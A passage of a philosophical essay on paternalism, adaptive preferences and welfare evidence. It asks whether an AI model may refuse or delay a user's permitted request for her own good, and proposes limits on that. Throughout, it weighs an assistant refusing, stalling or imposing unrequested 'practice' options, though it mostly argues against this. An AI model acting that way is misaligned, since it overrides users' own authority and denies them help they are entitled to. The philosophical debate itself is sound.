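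The results from richer countries are more mixed. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and the share of them in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 13 cents for every extra dollar they received. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. A later version of the paper gives larger estimates, with labour market participation 3.9 percentage points lower and income about $2,000 a year lower.

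In Germany, 122 people living alone on low to middling wages received €1,200 a month for three years. Researchers reported in 2025 that they kept working about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group. A trial of that size could easily miss a drop of an hour or so a week.

The American result is evidence that money reduces work a little. But people can take more time off when they are richer without any change in their tastes, just as they might buy better shoes. Tocqueville's claim also requires that relief make people keener to rely on relief. The best test would be to see what recipients do after the payments stop.

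Price and Song ran a test of this kind in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018). In the 1970s, an experiment in Seattle and Denver gave randomly chosen families extra benefits for three or five years. Four decades later, official records showed that adults in these families had earned about $1,800 a year less after the experiment than adults in the control group. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to have applied for disability benefits. Most of the lost earnings came between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that some people retired early. The study found no significant effects on their children.

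This is stronger evidence for Tocqueville's side than anything in the recent cash trials, and it concerns people's requests as well as their work. It doesn't show why they applied. Those who had worked less may have had fewer savings, or they may have learned how to fill in the forms. They were not significantly more likely to receive the benefits.

*Family Welfare Cultures* (Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad, 2014) provides similar evidence from Norway, but about the next generation. When people appealed rejected claims for disability insurance, the system assigned their cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The study used this to estimate how winning an appeal affected the person's family. A parent's win made their adult children 6 percentage points more likely to be on disability insurance themselves within five years, and 12 points more likely within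 ten. This may be because the children came to see disability insurance as a normal way to live. But a son with a bad back may also have learned from his father's appeal that it was worth making one himself. If so, he hadn't lost any judgment because of the earlier help, but had learned more about his options.

There is also decent evidence for Mead. Hamilton and colleagues (2001) followed more than 40,000 American single parents in eleven welfare-to-work programmes for five years, with some randomly assigned to a control group. Nearly all the programmes increased how much people worked and earned, which shows that a work requirement can change what people do. But the parents lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages, so their incomes hardly changed, and the gap in employment narrowed as people in the control groups found jobs too.

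### Who gets the diagnosis and who bears the mistakes

The evidence gives some support to the claim that help can encourage people to rely on it, but much less to officials' confidence in applying that claim to particular groups. *A Genealogy of Dependency* (Fraser and Gordon, 1994) traces how those groups changed. In pre-industrial England, a dependant was anyone who worked for somebody else, as most people did, and there was no shame in it. Independence meant owning enough property to live without working. As wage labour spread, white working men came to count as independent, while paupers, slaves, colonized peoples and housewives did not. By the late twentieth century, "dependency" suggested a defect of character, and Americans applied the word above all to single mothers on welfare, whom many of them pictured as Black.

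By the oldest of these standards, Mara is as independent as anyone could be, because she has a secure income and someone else to do the work. Nineteenth-century reformers worried about how a weekly allowance of bread affected a labourer's character, but they seldom asked how a lifetime of being served affected a duke. Fraser and Gordon found a similar division in the American system, where a retired worker who draws more from Social Security than he paid in is seen as collecting his due, while a mother who draws welfare is seen as dependent. An assistant that questioned Mara's request would at least not repeat this imbalance, which Zwarthoed also wanted to correct.

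Officials can also misjudge how common dependence is because of whom they see. Bane and Ellwood (1983) found that about half of all spells on the main American welfare programme for families lasted less than two years, and only about one in six lasted eight years or more. Yet at any given time, around half of the people on the programme were in one of those long spells, because people who left quickly were seldom there to be counted. Many who left quickly came back later, so the figures understate how long people relied on welfare over a lifetime. Even so, a caseworker who judged by the people in her waiting room would have overestimated how many people welfare had trapped. Mara's assistant has only one client, but a company that knew mainly its heaviest users could make the same mistake.

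When such a judgment is wrong, it harms the claimant. In 2018, Arkansas began to require some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. About 18,000 people lost their insurance within months. Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents by telephone and found no significant increase in employment. More than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had not heard of the rule or found the reporting confusing. The state meant to correct people who relied on help too readily, but most of those who lost insurance probably did not need correcting.

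An official who wrongly refuses a claim also saves money, and may never learn what happened to the claimant. If she wrongly approves one, an auditor can find it in the files. This probably affects how often officials find claimants to be dependent.

Mara is well above the threshold, so a wrong refusal would not leave her hungry or without a doctor. No taxpayer pays for her assistant, and nobody is likely to call her a scrounger. She can also complain or switch to another provider. The history of poor relief is therefore a weaker argument against questioning her request than against cutting a poor woman's benefits.

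The cash trials in Texas and Kenya are also weaker evidence about Mara than they may seem, whichever side they are used to support. Cash leaves people to make their own decisions and usually gives them a few more, such as whether to mend the roof or pay for a course, while Mara wants fewer. Nobody in the trials was paying a stranger to make personal decisions for them, such as whether to forgive a brother, so we can't use the results to predict what would happen to someone who did.

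## What discounting a request consists of

Premise 4 of the argument allows a helper to give less weight to poor guides, and "less weight" can mean two things. An evidential discount treats a request as weaker evidence of what is good for the person making it. An authority discount treats the request as having less claim to be followed, whatever it shows about that person's good. The first three premises are about how preferences form and how well they guide, so they support at most an evidential discount. Mara's assistant would also need an authority discount to refuse her for her own good.

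### Poor evidence and the right to decide

In LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina is a better judge than Ursula of where Ursula should study. Ursula may admit this and still resent being steered, because Tina's knowledge of education doesn't entitle her to guide Ursula's life. A request can also be good evidence of what would benefit the person making it, yet carry no authority. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) points out that $100 from your wallet might well do him good, but wanting it gives him no claim to it.

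Groll explains the difference by comparing belief with action. If an expert tells you something you know to be false, her word gives you no reason to believe it, since testimony matters only as a guide to the truth. But a demand can give you a reason to act even when you know that acting will do no good. His main example is Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but refuses the operation because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. His doctor may try to change his mind, but she must not operate. In Groll's view, Bob's refusal removes her medical reasons from the decision rather than outweighing them.

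Carl needs the same tube and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been competent to decide such things, so somebody else has to decide for him. His wishes still count, but only as part of what is good for him, because forcing surgery on him might harm him more than the tube would help.

Mara is much more like Bob. Comfort may have made her request a poor guide to her interests, but she understands what she is asking for, and she has the right to manage her own friendships. The assistant can therefore doubt that the arrangement would be good for her and still accept that the choice is hers.

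However, Bob is refusing something, while Mara is asking for something. Groll doesn't think Bob could insist on having an operation, since the doctor might have reasons against it that have nothing to do with him. Bob can insist only that the doctor not refuse him simply for his own good. Similarly, the company behind Mara's assistant could decline her request because the service costs too much to run, or because her friends object to hearing from software. She has a complaint if the company's only reason is that the help would be bad for her.

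A critic could reply that Mara isn't competent to make this choice. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* uses competence to settle who has the authority to decide, and argues that riskier decisions should require more competence. That requirement is controversial. Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications on it in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* and found 22 in favour, mostly on the grounds that it is intuitive and practical. Opponents mainly feared paternalism.

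Even if riskier choices require more competence, that requirement applies to the whole choice. According to *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, the authority to make a choice cannot be split into the authority to accept an option and the authority to reject it. So if Mara isn't competent to hand over the management of her friendships, she isn't competent to decide to keep managing them either. But the critic isn't proposing to take that decision away from her.

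In *Respect for what?*, Grill connects evidence and authority more loosely. On this view, respecting someone's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. Suppose Mara hands over the arranging of her brother's visits because she wrongly believes he doesn't care who does it. The assistant would then have some reason to consider what she would want if she knew he cared. But it could also just tell her, and she could decide again.

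### From helping as asked to refusing outright

An assistant that doubts Mara's request has several possible responses. In rough order of how much they override her, they are:

1. Help as asked. It takes over the decisions about friends and family.
2. Help and explain. It takes them over and tells her that she may lose touch with how her friends are.
3. Ask for her reasons. It asks why she wants this now, then helps once she has answered.
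4. Offer a version that keeps her practised. It proposes to sort her invitations and leave the final choice to her, much as the tutor-like AI in the school trial left students to do the mathematics. She can turn the offer down.
5. Delay. It waits a fortnight and helps if she still wants it to.
6. Refuse while others can help. She can still go to a secretary or another assistant.
7. Refuse as the only source of help. She has to carry on alone.

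The order depends on the details. A two-week delay hardly matters if Mara is planning for next summer, but it amounts to a refusal if the wedding is on Saturday. Asking for reasons is also a refusal if no answer would be good enough. The fourth response belongs much further down the order if the assistant insists on it.

An assistant that applies only an evidential discount can give any of the first four responses, as described. It can doubt the request, say so, and still leave the decision with Mara. The two refusals require an authority discount if their purpose is to protect her from her own choice.

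The assistant can disrespect Mara even by doing exactly what she asks. Groll imagines a doctor telling her patient Bob that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob is upset because the decision wasn't the doctor's to make. She treated his wish as one part of what is good for him and concluded that, on balance, he should have his way. The assistant would do the same to Mara if it told her that it had weighed everything and decided to let her hand over her friendships.

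### Where paternalism begins

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, if she has not consented to it, and if whoever is responsible does it only because they believe it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

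These conditions cover omissions, so they can cover a refusal to help. If the assistant refuses Mara purely for her own sake, it meets the second and third conditions. The first is harder to judge. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves the money to another, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to interfere with that child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy. Mara may be in the same position if other assistants would take the job. If none would, a refusal removes the option completely and is easier to call interference. Lying is clearly interference, so the assistant would meet the first condition if it pretended it couldn't read her calendar.

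*Policy Without Paternalism* (Begon, 2013) describes a broader account by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, which depends on motive. On this account, I act paternalistically if I substitute my judgment for yours, on something that concerns your interests or is legitimately under your control, because I think my judgment is better. Suppose you ask me to help you build some shelves, and I refuse because I think learning carpentry would do you good. I was free to refuse, but my reason makes the refusal paternalistic. The same is true of the man who thought his friend should learn to write her own love letters. By this standard, both refusals on the list are paternalistic if they are made for Mara's good, although the second leaves her worse off.

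Shiffrin also thinks it can be paternalistic to give people options they have said they would rather not have, for instance to strengthen their character by testing it. Mara has said she doesn't want to choose among invitations. If the assistant still sends her three to pick from every Friday to keep her in practice, it is being paternalistic by giving her more choice than she asked for. If it first persuades her that the practice is worth having, sending them isn't paternalistic. As Begon explains, reasoning with people engages their judgment instead of bypassing it, so explaining a worry or asking for reasons need not be paternalistic, even if Mara finds it tiresome.

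Delay is harder to classify. Mill imagined someone about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can warn him, so a soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him. Begon would permit such checks in any area that is legitimately under a person's control, even where no harm threatens, provided they are meant to ensure that the choice is voluntary. So the assistant might wait a day if Mara makes her request in a fury after a row with her brother. But they speak the same language, so the assistant can usually find out what it needs to know by asking her. If it keeps waiting once it knows that she has thought the matter through, the delay amounts to a refusal.

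A paternalistic refusal isn't necessarily wrong. Begon allows that some paternalism may be valuable between people who are close. Groll looks for the wrong in the helper's attitude. His example is Eleanor, who owns a large company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. He thinks she could have introduced the same policy to cut costs without wronging anyone. In his view, she wrongs her employees by assuming that they will fail to use the good judgment they are capable of, and that they need her judgment as a check on theirs. An assistant that refuses Mara because it thinks comfort has spoiled her judgment makes the same assumption. Groll admits that it is hard to say why this is wrong when the assumption is true, and he leaves the question open.

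### How sure the assistant would have to be

Suppose that the assistant may sometimes refuse Mara for her own good. It would still need to know how confident it must be that her request is misformed, meaning here that stunting conditions shaped it and that granting it would do her more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance that the request is misformed, *b* the benefit of granting a sound request and *c* the harm of granting a misformed one. If refusing counts as zero, the expected value of granting the request is

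(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*.

This is negative when *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which gives the rule:

Refuse only if *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *c*).

Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a disease they aren't sure a patient has. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with introducing it to medicine. Refusing Mara corresponds to treating the patient, since each helps if something is wrong and does harm if nothing is. How sure doctors need to be depends on what is at stake. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

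Suppose that *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, in invented units. If Mara's request is sound, handing over these decisions will greatly relieve her. If it is misformed, she will drift away from some of her friends, though she can take the decisions back. The bar is 10/14, so the assistant would have to be more than about 71 per cent sure that the request was misformed before discounting it.

If 10,000 people make requests like hers and 2,000 of the requests are misformed, a test that is right 80 per cent of the time for both kinds will flag 1,600 of the misformed requests and 1,600 of the 8,000 sound ones. The chance that a flagged request is misformed is therefore only 0.5, which is too low to justify refusal. If the assistant refused all the flagged requests, it would prevent 6,400 units of harm but forgo 16,000 units of benefit. For a flag to justify refusal, the test would have to be right about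 91 per cent of the time.

The result depends on the size of the harm and on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are misformed. The table keeps the benefit at 10 and the test's accuracy at 80 per cent.

| Misformed requests in 10,000 | Misformed and flagged | Sound but flagged | *p* for a flagged request | Harm of 4 (bar 0.71) | Harm of 15 (bar 0.40) | Harm of 40 (bar 0.20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
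| 500 | 400 | 1,900 | 0.17 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 0.31 | Grant | Grant | Refuse |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.50 | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 0.73 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

With a harm of 4, the rule allows refusal in the bottom row but not in the row above it. The assistant couldn't tell which row applied, because no study so far has measured the base rate of misformed requests and nobody has a test of known accuracy for them. It would also have to decide whom to compare Mara with, since misformed requests might be rare among all users but common among people who have had help for ten years.

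The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same difficulty for governments. If paternalism usually does more harm than good and we can't identify the exceptions, anyone who judges rules by their consequences should reject a rule that permits it, and shouldn't try to find the exceptions case by case either.

Helpers may also misjudge the threshold for helping. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, doctors typically said they wouldn't treat a patient whose chance of having the disease was below 20 to 50 per cent. Calculations from the harms and benefits of treatment put the threshold at about 2 to 3 per cent. One possible reason is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating. In Mara's case, that feeling would push the assistant towards refusing, because helping could contribute to the loss of her friends,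 while refusing would only leave her as she was. The company might feel this even more strongly, because the press would be more likely to report that an AI had ruined a customer's friendships than that a customer had spent another year dreading the phone.

### The wrong of being overruled

Under the rule, a refusal deprives Mara only of the help she would have had. But being respected as an independent agent may itself be part of a person's good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Let *w* be how bad it is for her to be overruled. Being overruled is this bad for her whether or not her request was misformed, so refusing is now worth −*w*, and the bar for refusing rises to (*b* + *w*)/(*b* + *c*). If *w* is 2, the bar rises from 0.71 to about 0.86. If *w* is 4, it reaches 1, and the assistant could never be sure enough to refuse. The same is true whenever being overruled is at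 least as bad for her as the harm it would prevent.

Bob would probably object that putting a number on *w* makes his authority one more ingredient of his good, which is the mistake his doctor made. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, discusses the view that paternalism towards competent adults is always wrong to some extent because it always violates a right. Someone with that view might still accept that a great enough harm could outweigh the right, but wouldn't measure the right by how much Mara's welfare suffers. On Groll's account of Bob, the doctor shouldn't do this calculation at all. The rule is therefore safest as a minimum requirement. A refusal that fails it is a mistake even if only Mara's good matters, but a refusal that passes it may still wrong her.

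### Responses between granting and refusing

The rule also assumes that the assistant must either grant the request or refuse it. Suppose it could also offer Mara a shortlist of invitations, with a sentence about each, and let her choose. Suppose this gives her 8 of the 10 units of benefit if her request is sound, and does 1 unit of harm instead of 4 if it is misformed. When *p* is 0.5, granting the request is worth 3, offering the shortlist 3.5 and refusing 0. The shortlist is the best option when *p* is between 0.4 and about 0.89, so the assistant would now have to be about 89 per cent certain that the request is misformed before refusing it, instead of 71 per cent.

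Asking for reasons works more like a medical test. Pauker and Kassirer added two further thresholds to their model, and a test is worth doing only if the probability of disease falls between them, because otherwise the result wouldn't change the treatment. Suppose Mara's answer correctly indicates whether her request is misformed 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If the first test has flagged her request, *p* starts at 0.5. A worrying answer raises it to 0.8 and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.2, so if the only alternatives are granting and refusing, the answer determines what the assistant should do. If the test hasn't flagged her request, *p* starts at about 0.06, and even a worrying answer raises it only to 0.2. The assistant would help anyway, so the question would waste her time. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if *p* is between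 about 0.38 and 0.91.

Asking Mara about a flagged request improves the expected result by 0.6 units, but the question may also annoy her. If the annoyance is greater than 0.6 units, the assistant should help without asking.

If the shortlist is also available, even a worrying answer doesn't justify refusal, because 0.8 is below the new threshold of 0.89. The assistant should offer her the shortlist. If she turns it down and repeats her original request, the assistant must either grant or refuse it. At 0.8, granting the request has an expected value of −1.2, so the assistant should still do as she asks if being overruled would harm her by more than 1.2 units.

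## Limits that could keep the discount from covering every request

The rule for refusing Mara depends on *p*, the chance that her request is misformed. Nobody has measured *p*, so an assistant that distrusts comfort can set it as high as it likes. Circumstances shape every request, so pointing to them doesn't show that hers is misformed. Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) grants that in one sense all our preferences are adaptive, since they reflect the options we can reasonably expect and a reasonable view of our own abilities. A boy whose village has a football pitch and no tennis court will probably grow up preferring football. If a helper may discount a preference just for being adapted, it may discount his preference and every request it receives.

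Nussbaum is more selective. She wants to examine how "habit, fear, low expectations, and unjust background conditions" deform people's choices and wishes. But few people are free of all four. Habit alone covers a man who has read the same newspaper since he was twenty and a woman who spends every August in the same cottage.

### Purified preferences

One way to narrow the discount is to compare a person's request with her idealized preference, meaning what she would want if she were better informed, more reflective or in better conditions. The helper would then doubt only requests that don't match this preference. However, *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that policies are more likely to override people's actual desires when the requirements for which desires count are stricter.

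Economists ran into this problem when experiments showed that people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked about selling it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this approach. They agree that owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

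"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" argues that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a shell of human psychology. It tests the assumption with the example of Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is an imagined person with Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If none of this settles which is more valuable overall, he makes no error by taking the one at the front, just as Joe does. So Joe may have no hidden preference for the cafeteria manager to discover.

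Infante and colleagues discuss choices that change with the display or the wording, whereas Mara's tastes grew over ten years. The difficulty seems greater in her case, because the manager can at least move the cake. To find out what Mara wants underneath her comfort, the assistant would have to subtract the effects of ten years of help, and then perhaps those of the self-reliant habits she had before. It is not clear that any view about her brother would remain.

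Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, doubts that any human being could have preferences based on complete information and unlimited mental abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has replied to this objection that we can still try to approximate such preferences. But how useful an approximation is depends on how large its errors are, and a helper cannot check its guess against what an ideal Mara would prefer.

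*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. That might help Mara if she wanted her brother to feel that she had chosen to visit him and also wanted software to choose for her. But a consistent wish to be looked after would pass that test.

Some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product on different tariffs, so a customer who picks a more expensive one pays too much. If Mara asked her assistant to renew such a contract, it could safely assume that she would prefer the cheaper one. It has no such ranking for choices about her family. Infante and colleagues also mention a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the child does want the chocolate and would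 enjoy it, so the wish is not a mistake. If the assistant thinks Mara's request is bad for her, it should tell her so rather than claim that the real Mara agrees with it.

### Four requests and six limits

If circumstances shape every request, the limits on the discount have to depend on something else. Three more invented cases can be used to test these limits. In each, the helper suspects that long experience of being helped has shaped the request.

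A man with a spinal injury has had an aide every morning and evening for fifteen years. The evening aide comes at eight, so he goes to bed at eight. He asks the council for care until eleven, and the official handling his case wonders whether he has become too used to being looked after. A university student has used an AI assistant for her schoolwork since she was fifteen, and she asks it to write her essays. A retired man who cooked for his family for forty years has found that he enjoys having meals delivered. He asks his daughter to arrange all his meals so that he never has to cook again, and he can pay for them.

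Most people would probably want the disabled man and the retired man to get what they ask for, and would worry about the student. The following six limits might produce those results.

1. Threshold: never discount a request if the person would be below the threshold without the help.
2. Abilities: refuse only help that would destroy an important ability to do without it.
3. Earlier consent: refuse only if the person agreed to this in advance.
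4. Deliberation: talk it through with her first, and count her objections against the diagnosis.
5. Time and appeal: make every refusal temporary, explain it and let her appeal.
6. Same test: apply the test equally to preferences for hardship and to the judge's own preferences.

The table shows whether each limit, used alone, would let the helper refuse for the person's own good. It leaves out costs and covers only cases where nobody has agreed to a refusal in advance.

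| Limit | Mara | Disabled man | Student | Retired man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abilities | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier consent | No | No | No | No |
| Deliberation | After talking | After talking | After talking | After talking |
| Time and appeal | For a while | For a while | For a while | For a while |
| Same test | No, on present evidence | No | Yes | No |

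### The threshold and the abilities worth keeping

The threshold limit protects deprived people like those whose contentment first made Sen and Nussbaum suspicious. Under this limit, nobody could refuse a hungry man a meal on the grounds that free meals would spoil him.

The wording of the limit matters for the disabled man because his present care may already put him above the threshold. A limit that protected only people currently below it would then exclude him because his care was working. The limit should therefore depend on where he would be without the help. Even then, an ungenerous official could set the threshold at being clean, fed and safe, and argue that he meets it even with an eight o'clock bedtime. He is protected only if the threshold includes something like being able to have supper with friends.

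Mara, the student and the retired man would all stay above the threshold without the help they want, so this limit would not keep their requests from being discounted. The argument about comfort is mainly about people like them.

The limit can also leave somebody worse off. Suppose a homeless woman asks a charity worker to deal with every official for her, and he agrees, giving her request the full weight the limit requires. Two years later he changes jobs, and she finds she can't face a benefits office alone, so his help has harmed her. Even under the limit, he could have offered to go with her while she did the talking.

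The abilities limit follows from Nussbaum's preference for capabilities over functionings. The daughter can't use it to make her father cook, since after forty years he would keep the skill or soon recover it. The official can't use it against the disabled man either, since the man can't get himself into bed at any hour. The student is still learning to build an argument, and if the assistant writes for her until she graduates, she may never learn. So the limit has to allow refusing help that stops an ability from developing, as well as help that destroys one. Whether it applies to Mara depends on how much practice friendship takes.

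A capability theorist who wants to protect abilities may end up requiring people to use them. Nussbaum would make children go to school and would have governments set safety standards instead of leaving health entirely to individual choice. She also thinks that the more other capabilities depend on a functioning, the stronger the case for promoting it. In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), Rutger Claassen used her exceptions to derive five categories in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings, and he argued that some of these categories may expand. For example, cooking helps people eat well, eating well keeps them healthy, and most other capabilities depend on health. The daughter could use this reasoning to justify making her father cook again.

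Robert Sugden has criticized Sen's approach on similar grounds, because it could allow society or theorists to judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty. Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, thinks the criticism succeeds on a narrow reading of Sen. It has less force against Nussbaum, who follows Mill in letting people act on any desire as long as they don't harm others. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* suggests that few capability theorists would force functionings on anyone, since most of them think this would backfire or violate the person's autonomy. That is reassuring about the theorists, but a keen helper would still need a short list of important abilities that it could not expand at will.

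A person can also keep every ability and still suffer from being helped. If Mara remains a good judge of people but her friends give up on her because only software ever replies, this limit gives the assistant no reason to hold back. The limit also protects people less the more they can do. If the disabled man could just about get himself into bed in an hour, the official could argue that an aide would cost him that ability.

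### Consent and deliberation

Requiring earlier consent would rule out all four refusals. But suppose the student had told her assistant in September not to write her essays, however hard she begged the night before a deadline. If it refused her in November, it would be following her own instruction, so the refusal wouldn't be paternalistic.

Infante and colleagues offer some support for doing what people ask when they have given no such instruction. They suggest treating citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices vary with context may still want their agents to respect those choices. Similarly, Mara may accept that comfort has shaped her and still want an assistant that does as she asks.

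Consent would have to be specific and deliberate, because otherwise a company could get round the limit by burying everybody's consent in its terms of service. Even then, the consent comes from one stage of a person's life. Ten years ago Mara might gladly have agreed that nobody should ever take over her friendships, but that preference had adapted to her circumstances too, so she needs a way to cancel. The student could have her instruction expire 48 hours after she withdraws it. That is long enough for most panics to pass, and it wouldn't bind her for the whole degree.

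The limit does not help someone who was never in a position to consent. The heir, for example, had no earlier, more independent period in which to ask for protection. People who see the danger in advance probably need the protection least.

Khader's answer to the charge of paternalism is to work out the diagnosis with the person concerned. According to a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the two of them decide together what flourishing would mean for this person, what prevents it and how to change that.

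Khader also warns helpers against "psychologizing the structural", which means treating someone's choice as what she wants, all things considered, when she is making the best of a bad situation. In Khader's view, an adaptive preference can be a rational response to bad conditions, and the helper should then change the conditions rather than the preference. The student may want her essays written because she works nights to pay her rent, in which case a cheaper room might help her more than a talk about effort. The disabled man may need an aide at bedtime only because the council never installed a hoist that he could operate himself.

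Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of life, and a helper can build on the parts where they already resist. Mara might hand over every invitation but insist on choosing her goddaughter's birthday present. The assistant could then ask what makes the present different.

Objections need to count as evidence against the diagnosis because under some theories they count as evidence for it. Denying the loss of an ability is part of a preference inversion, so if the student says she can write perfectly well, a suspicious assistant could take this as a symptom. It could equally take her agreement as a confession, and then nothing she said would count against the diagnosis.

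Suppose the assistant starts with *p*, the probability that the request is misformed, at 0.5. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people with sound requests would give a reasoned objection to the diagnosis, compared with 40 per cent of people with misformed ones. An objection should then lower *p* to about 0.33, and agreement should raise it to 0.75. If both groups objected equally often, her answer would not change *p*, and the assistant should look for other evidence, such as a page she had written on her own. The two answers could not both raise *p*, because an assistant that knew this in advance should already have started from a higher figure.

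People do not always agree after talking. According to the review, Khader's replies to the charge of paternalism work as long as the person prefers to flourish, and she admits that some people don't. The limit therefore has to specify who makes the final decision. If the helper makes it, the official can interview the disabled man and still refuse his request, whatever he says. Leaving the decision to the person who asked for help comes close to Mill's position in *On Liberty*, which Qizilbash quotes. Mill thought that others might offer a man advice, or even force it on his attention, but "he himself is the final judge".

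Giving the person the last word means that someone who understands the warning and insists will get both the help and the harm that comes with it. Deliberation also takes time and favours people who argue well. The disabled man may have explained his condition to a different assessor every year since his accident, so he could fairly object to another conversation about whether he really wants to stay up until eleven.

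### Temporary refusals and the same test for everyone

A refusal is easier to bear if it lapses after a month, comes with reasons and can be appealed. Requiring an explanation would also stop the assistant from quietly writing the student a bad essay to discourage her. But the same delay harms some people much more than others. The retired man can cook for another month, but the student's deadline will have passed. The disabled man will spend about 270 extra hours in bed if the official holds up his evening care for three months, and he can't recover that time by winning an appeal.

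Mill's example of the unsafe bridge shows how a permission to delay can be broadened. Mill would let someone hold a man back only if the bridge was certainly unsafe and there was no time to warn him. If there was only a danger, he thought an adult in a fit state to reflect should get a warning and decide for himself. Qizilbash explains that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested extending the argument behind this exception to many more cases in which people's choices don't serve their welfare. Qizilbash doubts that Mill would have agreed. With an exception that wide, a helper could renew a one-month refusal every month. To prevent this, each renewal would have to rest on new evidence, and someone who didn't share the helper's suspicion of comfort would have to hear appeals.

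Delaying help does little to protect someone whom it would harm slowly. A month's pause might stop Mara from handing over her family while angry. But if the arrangement is bad for her, the damage will probably take years.

Applying the same test to preferences for hardship goes against part of Nussbaum's method. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* explains that she discounts a habitual preference for going without a central capability but counts an equally habitual preference for having it. Nussbaum discusses videos that an organization of self-employed women in India made to show women their options. She points out that nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. In her view, the new preferences are better because of what the women now prefer.

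That is persuasive about hiding in the house, but her list includes neither cooking one's own dinner nor answering one's own invitations. A helper who distrusts the habit of being helped, but not the habit of managing alone, therefore needs some evidence that being helped does more harm.

Habit has also shaped the preferences of the person judging the request. The daughter may love cooking, and may have learned from her father that capable people feed themselves. If her only complaint is that he has got used to deliveries, she should be equally suspicious of what she has got used to. The official has chosen her own bedtime all her adult life, so she may hardly notice what people lose when they are put to bed at eight. A tutor who thinks the student should write her own essays has habits too, but he can point to evidence beyond his own taste, such as the school trial of AI help with mathematics,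 although that trial did not cover essays.

The same-test limit prevents favouritism but doesn't limit how much a helper may doubt, since a helper who distrusted every preference equally would comply with it. It also needs a default that the person's request stands when the test gives no reason to trust one preference over the other. Under that default, a helper may hold back even when her doubts are right. Perhaps the retired man used to cook for his neighbours and will now be lonely, but his daughter can't yet tell whether this worries her or she just likes to see him at the stove.

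### How few limits are enough

Deliberation and the same test are together enough to limit the discount, provided that deliberation leaves the final decision to the person and the test requires evidence that the help itself would do harm. Both are needed, because without the test the assistant could never refuse Mara for her own good, but it could question her about everything she asked for, and the disabled man might have to answer questions whenever he wanted a glass of water. If the person didn't have the final decision, a helper with good evidence could refuse anything unhealthy, including Joe's cake.

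With both limits in place, the threshold adds little, because no competent person can be refused help for her own good. A helper also doesn't need a list of important abilities, although the likely loss of one may be its best evidence of harm. Earlier consent is still useful because it gives the student the final say in September. A time limit matters only for the pause while she and the helper talk, which should be as short as the conversation allows.

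Under these limits, the assistant must not refuse the student for her own sake if she has heard the tutor's evidence and still wants her essays written. But many people who would refuse her are probably thinking of the other students on her course and of her university, which she would deceive by handing in the work as her own. The limits do not affect those reasons, because they apply only to refusals for the person's own good. If she were taking an unmarked evening class for pleasure, refusing her would be much harder to justify, however little she learned.

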